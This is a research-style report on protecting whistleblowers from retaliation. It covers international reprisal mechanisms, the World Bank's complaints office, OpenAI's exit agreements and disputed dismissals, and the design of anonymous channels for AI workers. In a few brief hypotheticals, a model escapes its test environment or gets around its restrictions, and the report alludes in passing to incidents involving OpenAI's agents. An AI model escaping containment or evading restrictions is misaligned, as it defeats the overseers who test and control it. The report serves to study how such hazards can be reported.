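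Binding orders don't always work either. In 1998 the Commission asked the Court to stop Trinidad and Tobago from executing prisoners whose complaints it was still examining, and the Court ordered the state to keep them alive. In June 1999 Trinidad and Tobago hanged one of the prisoners under the Court's protection, Joey Ramiah, and in 2002 the Court held that the state had violated his right to life. The European judges cited the Court's orders in the Trinidad and Tobago proceedings when they ruled against Turkey. Both cases concern states that were determined to act quickly, so they are weak evidence of how well the many less dramatic orders work.

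The Commission has also worked with the UN's human rights office in Latin America since October 2017. According to Sinclair, their joint mechanism is meant to protect human rights defenders in the region, including from reprisals for cooperating with either organization.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has made its special rapporteur on human rights defenders its focal point on reprisals. The focal point gathers allegations from people who have dealt with the African human rights system and raises them with governments. Sinclair recommends its 2019 fact sheet as an example of the clear public guidance that the UN's senior official still lacks. But like the UN, the focal point can't make a government comply, and it has no authority over private employers.

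### Environmental treaties that mention private retaliation

The Aarhus Convention gives people, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, the right to get environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. Its Article 3(8) requires states to ensure that no one suffers for using these rights. Weber (2022) compares the provision to a "sleeping beauty" because, for years, people had alleged a breach in only a handful of cases before the committee that monitors compliance. Yet according to UN News' *'Landmark decision' gives legal teeth to protect environmental defenders* (2021), people had reported persecution, penalization or harassment of environmental defenders in 16 of the convention's countries since January 2017.

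In October 2021 the member states responded by setting up a rapid response mechanism, which consists mainly of a Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders. Michel Forst became the first in June 2022. Members of the public, member states and the convention's secretariat can all send him confidential complaints. Complainants don't have to try the national courts first, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Aarhus Convention gets new mechanism to protect environmental defenders* (2021). He can act when someone is suffering retaliation or faces an imminent threat of it.

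The retaliation can come from a company. EEB's *World's First Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders now at the other end* (2022), from a network of European environmental groups, lists dismissal, surveillance, detention and murder among its forms. Forst, the special rapporteur, can contact public authorities directly and issue immediate protection measures. According to ISHR's training material, he can also refer a case to the compliance committee. The committee may then hold a hearing and adopt findings and recommendations.

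UN News contrasted this "binding legal framework" with older schemes that relied mainly on political pressure through the media. The treaty is binding, but only on governments. If a mining company fires a geologist for passing on pollution data, Forst can press the government to make the company stop, but a government that supports the mine may do very little. In October 2025 he published a report on the complaints he receives (Forst 2025, *New report*). The complaints show that people want the mechanism, but finding out whether it protects them would take a survey of the complainants, like Spannagel's.

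The mechanism covers only environmental rights. Someone harassed for requesting figures on a data center's water use might qualify, but someone who reported that a model could help build a weapon probably wouldn't. It is still a useful precedent for AI because it gave victims a new way to invoke a legal ban without changing the ban itself. Before 2021, a victim had to bring a formal case about a state's compliance, but victims can now send a confidential message to someone whose job is to respond quickly.

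Latin America and the Caribbean have a similar treaty, the Escazú Agreement, in force since April 2021. Article 9 requires states to protect people who defend human rights in environmental matters and ensure they can work safely. Members of the public can complain about a state to a committee, which may withhold information that would expose someone to reprisals. The committee started work in April 2024. Two years later it had received some complaints but concluded none, according to Sinclair.

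### When the company has borrowed from the World Bank

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies and invests in them. Suppose it finances a mine and the neighbors complain that their water has gone bad. The mine's managers, its security guards and its allies in local government have the most reason to silence them. Since 1999, communities have been able to take such complaints to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), an office that is independent of the IFC's management and reports to its board. CAO can mediate between the complainants and the company (“dispute resolution”) or investigate whether the IFC followed its own environmental and social rules. It also handles complaints about projects backed by the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), another member of the group.

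While CAO was drafting its approach to threats and reprisals, Human Rights Watch (2016) urged it to protect everyone who engages with a complaint or is thought to be involved, because people who don't sign the complaint can also be at risk. CAO adopted the approach in April 2018, and the IFC announced a zero-tolerance policy six months later. CAO's policy now covers people other than complainants who are involved in its work. CAO's *Addressing Concerns of Reprisals* mentions violence and imprisonment, but also fears that an AI contractor would recognize, such as those for a person's job, standing at work and future job prospects.

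CAO (2024) published an outside review of how this works in practice, by Adam Shapiro, a consultant who specializes in threats and reprisals. People can complain by email, phone, text or messaging app, or in person during a visit. CAO takes any report of a threat seriously before anyone has confirmed it, because evidence may be impossible to get or too dangerous to share. This frustrates some IFC staff, who may have heard only the client's denial. But an office that required proof first would mostly help people whose persecutors had left evidence.

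CAO then records the risks in a Risk Log, asking the complainants what they are afraid of and adding its own research on the country. The complaint offices of the Green Climate Fund and the Inter-American Development Bank do more of this research and raise dangers that complainants may not have considered. Shapiro thought this method was more robust. If complainants disagree, the office still has the risk on file in case it becomes relevant later. For field visits, CAO staff have to get a security briefing from the World Bank's staff in the country without telling them everything about the trip.

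CAO plans protection with the complainant. They discuss who may learn the person's name, how to communicate safely and what to ask of the IFC, and staff keep checking in as the case proceeds. Complainants can also review CAO's draft documents. This is a clear improvement on the UN's practice, under which some victims learned only years later what officials had done for them. But CAO depends heavily on complainants to suggest what it should do, and a farmer who has never dealt with a bank can't be expected to know what a bank can do. Shapiro recommended that CAO draw up an internal list of possible actions.

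CAO's own staff recognize that they have little power to protect anyone. The IFC has much more, because the client wants its money and goodwill. It can press the client to stop the threats, and it can ultimately pull out of the project. It can also apply milder pressure by having an IFC official observe the mediation. One IFC employee described this as "soft power", since it shows the client that the lender cares how the process turns out. Nearly everyone Shapiro asked thought that having an observer improved both the outcome of the complaint and the complainants' safety, but neither CAO nor the IFC had kept data on it. At the Inter-American Development Bank, the lender is a full party to the mediation, and its complaint office says this makes clients take retaliation seriously.

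### How well the lender's pressure works

Just under half of CAO's roughly 50 current cases involved concerns about threats or reprisals, about the same proportion as in all its cases since 2018. Shapiro read every Risk Log from 2021 to 2023 and interviewed 12 people at CAO, six at the IFC and MIGA, staff at other banks' complaint offices, and six civil society organizations. His list of interviewees includes no complainants. CAO also selected the documents for him, and two of its employees managed the review. His review is therefore a good and frank account of how the office works, but it is poor evidence of whether people ended up safer.

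Nobody could have answered that question from CAO's records anyway. The Risk Logs were Word documents with no standard naming system, and some existed in several versions. The logs often recorded that a complainant had asked for help but not whether CAO had done anything about it. The office counted cases and threats, which, as Shapiro writes, "ultimately just describes the problem". He wanted a proper database and an index of which measures had worked against which kinds of threat.

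Keeping complaints confidential often conflicted with protecting the people who made them. CAO staff worried that "telling IFC means telling 20 people", so they sometimes wouldn't reveal even how many people had received threats. IFC staff replied that they couldn't stop a threat they didn't know about. In one case that CAO shared with another bank's complaint office, the two offices took about a year to agree on confidentiality terms, and the complainant may have gone without protection in the meantime. Any AI regulator that takes confidential reports will face the same problem, because telling an employer not to retaliate against someone strongly hints at who that person is.

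Shapiro proposed handling the threats separately from the complaint. With the complainant's consent, one person at CAO would regularly brief one person at the IFC about new threats, under a written confidentiality agreement. The IFC could then start work without seeing the rest of the file. He admitted that a client might still guess the complainant's identity from the threat itself. The proposal seems sensible for a village of two thousand people but less so for a team of six engineers, where the complainant would be easier to identify.

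The IFC also has mixed motives, since a complaint about a client's project can become a complaint about the IFC. Some of its staff had feared for their jobs when a project went to CAO, though the fear eased once they took part in the process. CAO staff wondered whether the IFC cared more about protecting people or about getting projects back on track. Some IFC field staff suspected complainants of having other agendas. Civil society groups alleged that members of the World Bank's board had pressed for complaints to be dropped. Shapiro didn't establish whether this was true, but he called it serious and recommended an investigation.

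Delay tends to help the company, which can pay lawyers for as long as the mediation lasts. Complainants remain exposed to threats during that time and may look obstructive if they walk out. Shapiro found strong evidence that one client had drawn out a mediation partly to impress other potential investors. Even so, civil society groups generally spoke very favorably of how CAO dealt with threats during mediation, though some thought it less effective when investigating the IFC's compliance.

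Part of that weakness may lie in the IFC's rules. Its Performance Standards, which clients must meet, require each client to run a complaints procedure that works "without retribution", according to an IFC position statement. But no standard deals specifically with reprisals, so they can be overlooked among other findings. In *How can IFC address policy gaps around reprisals in its Sustainability Framework*, the Bank Information Center, which campaigns on development finance, credits the IFC with assigning a team to write procedures for reprisals and with producing a guidance note, but still sees gaps in the policy itself.

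The IFC's strongest threat is to leave a project, but it can do this only once. After leaving, it loses most of its influence over the client, and the client may blame the complainants for the lost money. Shapiro suggested that development banks share a list of companies with unresolved reprisals and, for at least ten years, check it before lending again. He also suggested that clients deposit money with the World Bank, which would keep it for a while after the project to compensate victims. Both ideas would need agreement from institutions well beyond CAO.

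A leading AI company doesn't need a development loan, so a bank is unlikely to have this kind of leverage over it. The company may, however, have similar leverage over its suppliers. A firm in Nairobi that labels data or tests models may get most of its income from one AI company, which could write protection for people who report hazards into the contract. If the firm then dismissed a tester for reporting a hazard, the AI company could demand that the tester be reinstated, without going to court in either country. But the AI company would have the same mixed motives as the IFC, especially if the hazard was in its own model. The tester would need to be able to complain to a body like CAO that answers to neither firm's management.

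| | Speed | Binding force | Reach over companies | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Court** | Days or weeks for an interim measure, years for a judgment | Binds states | Only through the state | States usually comply, but the Court grants few requests |
| **Inter-American Commission** | Designed for urgent cases | Some states deny that its measures bind them | Only through the state | Unclear |
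| **Inter-American Court** | Designed for urgent cases, but may need a request from the Commission | Binds states that accept its jurisdiction, which excludes the US | Only through the state | Unclear overall; one state hanged a man under its protection |
| **African focal point** | Varies | None | None directly | Unclear |
| **Aarhus rapporteur** | Can act at once, before national courts | The treaty binds states | Covers retaliation by companies, but works through the state | Complaints arrive; results unclear |
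| **Escazú committee** | No complaint concluded in its first two years | The treaty binds states | Only through the state | None yet |
| **CAO and the IFC** | Quick to make contact, but a dispute over confidentiality took a year | Bank policy, backed by the threat of withdrawal | Direct, as long as the company is a client | Good reviews of mediation from civil society groups; no reliable record of outcomes |

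## How have people who raised AI concerns been punished?

The UN has recorded hundreds of reprisals. Far less is publicly documented about AI workers, and much of that comes from OpenAI. The clearest evidence from OpenAI is a contract that threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares. Dismissals are harder to judge because the employer usually gives another reason, which outsiders can't check.

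### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. According to passages quoted by Futurism, the agreement forbade them from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned by staying for a set time. Equity often makes up most of a tech worker's pay, and Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

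OpenAI could also pressure departing employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale, and its documents let it decide who could take part. When one former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his shares and instead wrote that he would be shut out of future sales. That might have left him unable to sell shares worth millions of dollars. At least two people had seven days to sign, and most of those who left gave in.

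Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME, refused to agree to a non-disparagement clause. He wanted to stay free to criticize the company, although he didn't yet know what he would want to say. By his own estimate, the equity he put at risk made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. A non-disparagement clause bars criticism even when it uses only public facts, whereas a confidentiality clause bars revealing the company's secrets. He could therefore say that OpenAI was reckless, but he couldn't describe any internal test that proved it.

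OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on May 18 and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Five days later, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it, but not those whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

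People still dispute what Altman knew. He said he had been unaware of the provision, but Vox published company documents from April 2023 that contained it and carried his signature. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that OpenAI did not respond directly to that accusation. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he also held much of his savings in OpenAI shares and said he could lose a lot of money if Musk, whose lawsuit he was supporting, won.

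The terms are well documented, and OpenAI apologized for them. OpenAI denies ever carrying out the threat, but the threat itself counts as retaliation. Its effect is impossible to measure because nobody knows what the people who signed would otherwise have said.

On June 4, less than two weeks after the retreat, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to TIME. The employees asked the companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, and to stop using vested equity to punish criticism. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture that tolerates open criticism. They also asked companies not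 to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, but accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first if one exists.

The signatures on the letter are evidence that employees feared retaliation. Six people withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", but they described no specific incident, so readers can't tell from the letter how often retaliation happened.

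### What US law already says about gag clauses

Several US rules already limit contracts that stop people from speaking, though mostly when the speech concerns something illegal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, forbids anyone from impeding a person's efforts to tell its staff about a possible violation of securities law. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies. It charged a co-founder of NS8, a fraud-detection company, who had restricted an employee's access to the company's computer systems after the employee raised a concern with him, according to Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower’s ability to communicate*.

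OpenAI insiders invoked this rule in July 2024, when they asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, then asked Altman how many employees had requested this consent and whether OpenAI had granted it. OpenAI's later corrections would not in themselves rule out a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned KBR, an engineering contractor, over its confidentiality wording even though KBR had agreed to fix it.

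The rule protects only reports about securities violations, which usually involve misleading investors. An engineer who learned that a model had escaped from its test environment could rely on the rule if the company had told investors that this had never happened. The engineer would have a much weaker case if the company had said nothing to investors about escapes.

A company can also threaten to sue over trade secrets. At an AI company, these might include much of what an incident report needs, such as how the company trained the model or set up the test. According to govinfo's *Economic espionage*, federal law gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The law doesn't mention foreign regulators or journalists. Contractors and consultants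 have the same immunity as employees, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker, according to govinfo. Since the immunity covers liability under trade secret law, a company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bars employers from using exit agreements to stop departing workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. This covers any conduct the worker reasonably believes is unlawful, according to LegiScan's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021). The employer must also give the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met that requirement, since a week normally contains five business days, but it left little time to find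 a lawyer who understood private shares. Companies may still protect confidential information unrelated to unlawful acts.

In 2025, California went further with SB 53, which bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the authorities, or the right people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law's text, reproduced by FindLaw, doesn't require the danger to be illegal, but it doesn't protect someone who goes to the press.

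Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI publicly over risks that were probably legal, and these rules would have done little for him. A 2023 ruling by the National Labor Relations Board might have helped. It severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, although not for supervisors (IT Brew, 2024). But the ruling rests on workers' right to discuss their working conditions with each other, which may not cover a warning about what a model could do to people outside the company. The board also tends to reverse its rulings when its membership changes.

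Grassley has since proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers, and 22 groups have backed his bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

### A disputed dismissal

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had just been on leave. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, relying partly on anonymous sources, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

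OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement printed by The Currency. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, which also included child safety. They present the case as part of a pattern at AI companies but concede that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

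The dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which fits retaliation but is weaker evidence of it than it seems. Part of a policy executive's job is to object to risky launches, so almost any dismissal of such a person will come soon after an objection. But an employer that wanted a pretext would do well to pick a personnel matter that outsiders can't examine. It would help to know when the colleague complained and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of the same thing. Without that information, the motive for the dismissal remains unclear.

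Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself discourages employees still at the company from objecting. That effect depends on what her former colleagues believe. If they think she lost her job for objecting, some may keep quiet, even if OpenAI's account is true.

### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned in a post on X that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which called him a whistleblower, reported that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He chose to leave, and he had not yet earned the shares he gave up. OpenAI, by contrast, had threatened to take shares that people had already earned if they didn't promise silence.

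Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. He was warning about the direction of the industry rather than reporting an incident, and nothing suggests that Anthropic punished him for it. David Robinson, who left OpenAI the same autumn, had also resigned when he spoke. Counting either of them as a victim of retaliation would overstate the number of known cases in AI.

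Resignations show that speaking out can cost employees money even when nobody retaliates. An employee who thinks public criticism is incompatible with the job has to give up future pay before saying anything. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Someone with no savings, or whose visa depends on the job, would find it much harder to make the same choice.

### What 30 famous cases can show

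There are few AI cases, so other industries are a possible source of numbers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Nearly three quarters are American. Beri spent roughly an hour and a half to three hours researching each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work rather than Wikipedia articles.

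| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting | 43–83% |

The lower figure in each range counts only the cases with clear evidence, and the upper figure adds every case where the sources were inconclusive. Retaliation clearly occurred in 17 cases and may have occurred in three more.

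The range for fear is so wide because Beri could judge it in only 18 cases, and fear was a deterrent in 13 of them. Everyone in the sample reported anyway, so the figure leaves out people whom fear stopped altogether and doesn't measure how much more reporting a company would get by removing the fear. In at least 40% of cases, people also doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it.

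Four people, or 13%, are known to have received death threats. Three worked for private companies: John Michael Gavitt had reported on GE Aircraft Engines, Arnold Gundersen on Nuclear Energy Services and Christoph Meili on the Union Bank of Switzerland. The fourth was Mukesh Kapila, whose case involved the UN and the Sudanese government. The three private-sector cases are a reason not to dismiss the possibility of violence in the AI industry, but four cases are far too few to estimate how likely it is.

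Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favors famous and successful whistleblowers. This can greatly inflate the retaliation rate, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report a concern and 50 of them suffer retaliation, a true rate of 5%. If 40% of the people who suffered retaliation become well known but only 2% of the others do, a list of famous cases will contain 20 people who suffered retaliation and 19 who didn't. The retaliation rate in that list would be about one half, roughly ten times the true rate.

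Their main defense of the sample doesn't establish how often employers retaliate. They note that some of its patterns match studies without this bias, but those patterns concern whistleblowers' moral motives and their tendency to move toward outside recipients. The sample could also understate some harms, since journalists are more likely to notice a firing than a missed promotion. And because it has only 30 cases, allowing for chance, the share of listed whistleblowers with clear evidence of retaliation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to just over 70%.

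The study is good evidence that retaliation can take many forms and can affect senior, well-educated people, who made up much of the sample. It provides very little evidence about how likely retaliation is for an engineer who tells a manager about a worrying test result, because most such conversations probably end with a fix or a disagreement and never reach a newspaper. Estimating that likelihood would require following everyone at several AI companies who raised a concern, even if only internally, for long enough to see whether their pay and careers suffered.

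### When the retaliator is a company

Unlike the governments in Spannagel's study, the companies in these AI cases acted through pay, shares and contracts, without violence. The harm is therefore less severe and, in principle, easier to remedy, because a court can order a company to return money but can't undo years in prison. Still, if a worker loses a visa along with the job, the money may come too late to help much.

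Company retaliation is also easier to deny than government retaliation. A government can lie about why it jailed someone, but other people can usually see that the person is in prison. Companies dismiss people every day, often for ordinary reasons that they may be legally required to keep private. If a company excludes someone from a share sale, that person may be the only one outside the company who knows.

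People in both settings can still face retaliation after they leave. Some people who informed the UN moved abroad but still worried about relatives at home. Former OpenAI employees still held shares that the company could stop them from selling. Being unable to sell shares is far less serious than having a relative in jail, but both threats can keep someone quiet for years after leaving. Protection that ends on an employee's last day would not cover retaliation after that date.

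Publicity worked much faster against OpenAI than it usually does against governments. The company backed down in six days, while Anexa Alfred Cunningham was still unable to return to Nicaragua three years after the UN named her case. OpenAI needed to recruit and keep researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and they were angry about a written rule that affected them all. Colleagues have much less reason to unite over a single disputed dismissal. Contractors who are easy to replace would also have less bargaining power.

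The UN has found that a country can have few recorded reprisals because people are too frightened to report them. Similarly, a company can have few whistleblowers because its employees have all signed lifelong agreements to stay silent. A regulator that counted complaints would have rated OpenAI well in the years before May 2024, when the clause was in force and hardly anyone outside the company knew about it.

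It also makes sense for regulators to follow up with the person who raised the concern, although Spannagel's evidence for this is weak. A company that backs down under pressure can still retaliate at the next pay review or share sale, after journalists have moved on. Checking on the person at those times would take a regulator little effort. The regulator should first agree with the person on what to ask the company, because even a well-meant question about someone's shares could reveal who had talked.

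## Can a confidential channel keep a reporter's identity safe?

An employer can't single out a reporter it hasn't identified, so hiding the reporter's name can prevent retaliation rather than compensate for it afterward. A service that offers to hide a name may be offering confidentiality, anonymity or encryption, which protect the name from different people. A confidential channel relies on the recipient to keep the name secret. An anonymous report, such as an unsigned letter, gives the recipient no name to reveal. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but that person will still see the reporter's name if the message is signed.

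A company can also identify a reporter without the recipient's help, because it runs the computers where the reporter found the evidence.

### Where a report leaves traces

Suppose an engineer opens an evaluation log, a record of what a model did during a test, and sees that the model got around its restrictions. The server records who opened the log and when, perhaps weeks before the engineer thinks of reporting anything. Copying or printing the file may leave further records. According to TIME, employers also restrict access to information, install monitoring software on phones and computers, and use AI to look for unusual behavior. Some of this is justified, because spies and thieves want the same files. In 2022 Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, carried two suitcases of hard drives, phones and documents to a Guardian reporter in a Geneva hotel. He now thinks surveillance has made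 such a disclosure impossible, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

Sending the report from a work laptop can show the company that someone visited a whistleblowing site, even if encryption hides what they typed. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, runs an advice service that works only over Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. AIWI's *Third Opinion* tells people to use a private computer and, if possible, a public network they don't regularly use. It also suggests disguising the reporter's writing style by rewriting the text with an AI model that runs on their own machine. Using the employer's chatbot for this would give the employer a draft of the report.

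Somebody has to read the report, and every extra reader might reveal something that identifies the reporter. Public bodies also pass files to each other. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general may send employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. When doing so, the attorney general must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the law doesn't include the reporter's identity in that list. It does exempt the reports from public records requests.

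Answering follow-up questions makes a report more useful but also makes the reporter easier to identify. If an investigator asks how the reporter knows that a manager saw an alert, the honest answer may be "I was in the room", and perhaps only five people were. In an internal channel, a gap in replies can also be a clue, for instance if it coincides with one engineer's two-week vacation.

The investigation can also reveal what the reporter saw. If a regulator demands a single log from a particular night, the company knows to check who opened it. Demanding every evaluation log from that quarter would hide the reporter better, but someone would have to read them all.

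The company eventually has to hear the allegation so that it can respond or fix the fault, and it can then compare the wording with its own files. OpenAI reportedly does this with news stories about its internal affairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, its security team feeds the article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model then suggests which files or channels contained the information and lists who had access to them. The story comes from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The same search would work on a regulator's letter that quoted a report, so a careful regulator would paraphrase the report instead.

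### From 200 people to three

Privacy researchers use the term "anonymity set" for the group of people who could have sent a message, given what an observer knows. Suppose a regulator asks a company about the log in the example above, and the company wants to find out who told the regulator. Two hundred employees could open the log. Twelve of them opened it that week, and three of those twelve had objected to the model's launch.

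| What the company looks at | People left | Chance for each, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access to the log | 200 | 0.5% |
| Who opened it that week | 12 | 8.3% |
| Who had also objected to the launch | 3 | 33.3% |

Even the strongest encryption would not protect the reporter's identity here. The company did not need to read the report in transit, because it already had the access list, the server records and the minutes of the launch meeting.

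The figures in the last column are 1/k, where k is the number of people left. This estimate assumes that exactly one person reported, that this person is among the k, and that the company has no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. Each assumption can fail. For example, someone who opened the log may have shown a screenshot to a colleague who then reported it without appearing in the server records, in which case none of the twelve is the reporter.

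Objecting to a launch is also only a clue to who the reporter is. Suppose an objector is ten times as likely to report as someone who didn't object. The three objectors then have a combined weight of 30 and the other nine people a combined weight of 9, so each objector has a 10 in 39 chance of being the reporter, or about 26%. There is still a 23% chance that the reporter is one of the nine. If the company rules out those nine, each objector's chance rises to a third. If it also suspects one objector twice as much as each of the other two, that person's chance rises to a half.

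A small anonymity set also puts the reporter's colleagues at risk. A manager who wants revenge may not care about the difference between 26% and 50%. The company could leave all three people out of the next round of promotions, which would punish at least two of them for something they didn't do.

A reporter can enlarge the group of possible sources by leaving out dates or by relying on a document that hundreds of people have read, but a vaguer report is harder to check. Waiting until more people have seen the log also helps, but it gives the hazard time to grow, as it did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

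The example also implies that people who raise a concern with their manager first, as most companies would like, become one of the few suspects if someone later goes to a regulator. Going straight to an anonymous channel would be safer for them, but the manager would lose the chance to fix the problem that day.

### The channels that exist

On November 24, 2025, the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, opened what AIWI called the world's first whistleblowing channel for AI professionals. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that people with a professional connection to an AI provider can use it, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them answer questions and follow the case without giving their names, according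 to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

Three staff members receive reports sent through the AI Office's channel, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI isn't a neutral source, since it gave the AI Office limited advice on the channel's policies, but it concedes that it can't verify the protections in practice. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the reporter within 14 whether it can handle the case. It aims to give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Someone in California can use the channel, but without EU protection against retaliation. The Commission's page gives no figures on the channel's use.

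Ordinary users of an AI product can complain to the AI Office, but not anonymously, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires their identity and contact details.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to run their own anonymous reporting channels. Employees can use them to report, in good faith, catastrophic dangers covered by the law or violations of the law's safety rules. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, so it needs a way to write to someone whose identity it doesn't know. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

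That exception doesn't cover a report that describes a dangerous test without blaming anyone, so every officer and director gets to see it, including any who approved the test. It also doesn't stop an officer who has read an accusation from telling the accused colleague about it.

The duty also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a company offers the channel to them alone, it knows every message comes from a fairly small group. Opening it to all staff would hide the safety team among thousands of others, at little extra cost. The law leaves open who runs the channel, so a company could hire an outside firm. That would keep the raw reports away from colleagues who might recognize the author, although the firm would still depend on the company for its fee.

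Employees covered by SB 53 can also use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) reported in September that New York Attorney General Letitia James had invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially. Many companies also have a general hotline for complaints such as fraud or harassment. Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers in tech and government, advises people to consider avoiding hotlines run by human resources. That is sensible advice for someone who fears their employer, unless the hazard is urgent.

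Independent groups can help people decide what to do before they report anything. Third Opinion, AIWI's advice service, is for people who aren't sure whether their concern is serious. They submit a question that contains nothing confidential, and AIWI helps refine it, finds independent experts and passes on their answers. In AIWI's example, a man at a fictional lab wonders whether his employer is wrong not to publish its model evaluations. AIWI helps him ask instead which factors should determine whether any lab publishes them. He gets the answers after three weeks, and the experts never learn where he works.

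This works well for questions about general practice. It would probably have been less useful to someone watching OpenAI's agents in June, because three weeks was too long and an expert would have needed the details that AIWI tells people to leave out. Insiders whose case is already serious can turn to lawyers. Whistleblower Aid offers secure first contact and then legal representation. According to AIWI, about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in tech.

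### Waiting for a second report

Several people at a company may share a worry without knowing it, because nobody wants to be the first to speak. Information escrow is meant to solve this. A reporter deposits a report, and nobody acts on it until another person deposits one about the same matter.

Psst opened such a "safe" in January 2025. Users pick their industry, employer and subject from drop-down lists. They can ask for a free lawyer at once or leave their information until someone else reports a similar concern. Psst's lawyers look for matches and put the two people in touch if both agree. Each can also get legally privileged advice, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, so a court will normally not force the lawyer to reveal what they discussed.

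Jennifer Gibson, who co-founded Psst, has found that whistleblowers who come forward as a group tend to fare better. One of Psst's first cases involved several former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies. Gibson told TIME that Microsoft couldn't immediately tell which of them had supplied the information, so it couldn't target one individual.

Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, according to GIJN, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the safe. Gibson said the system had found at least one match. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer right away rather than wait, which may partly explain the low number of matches.

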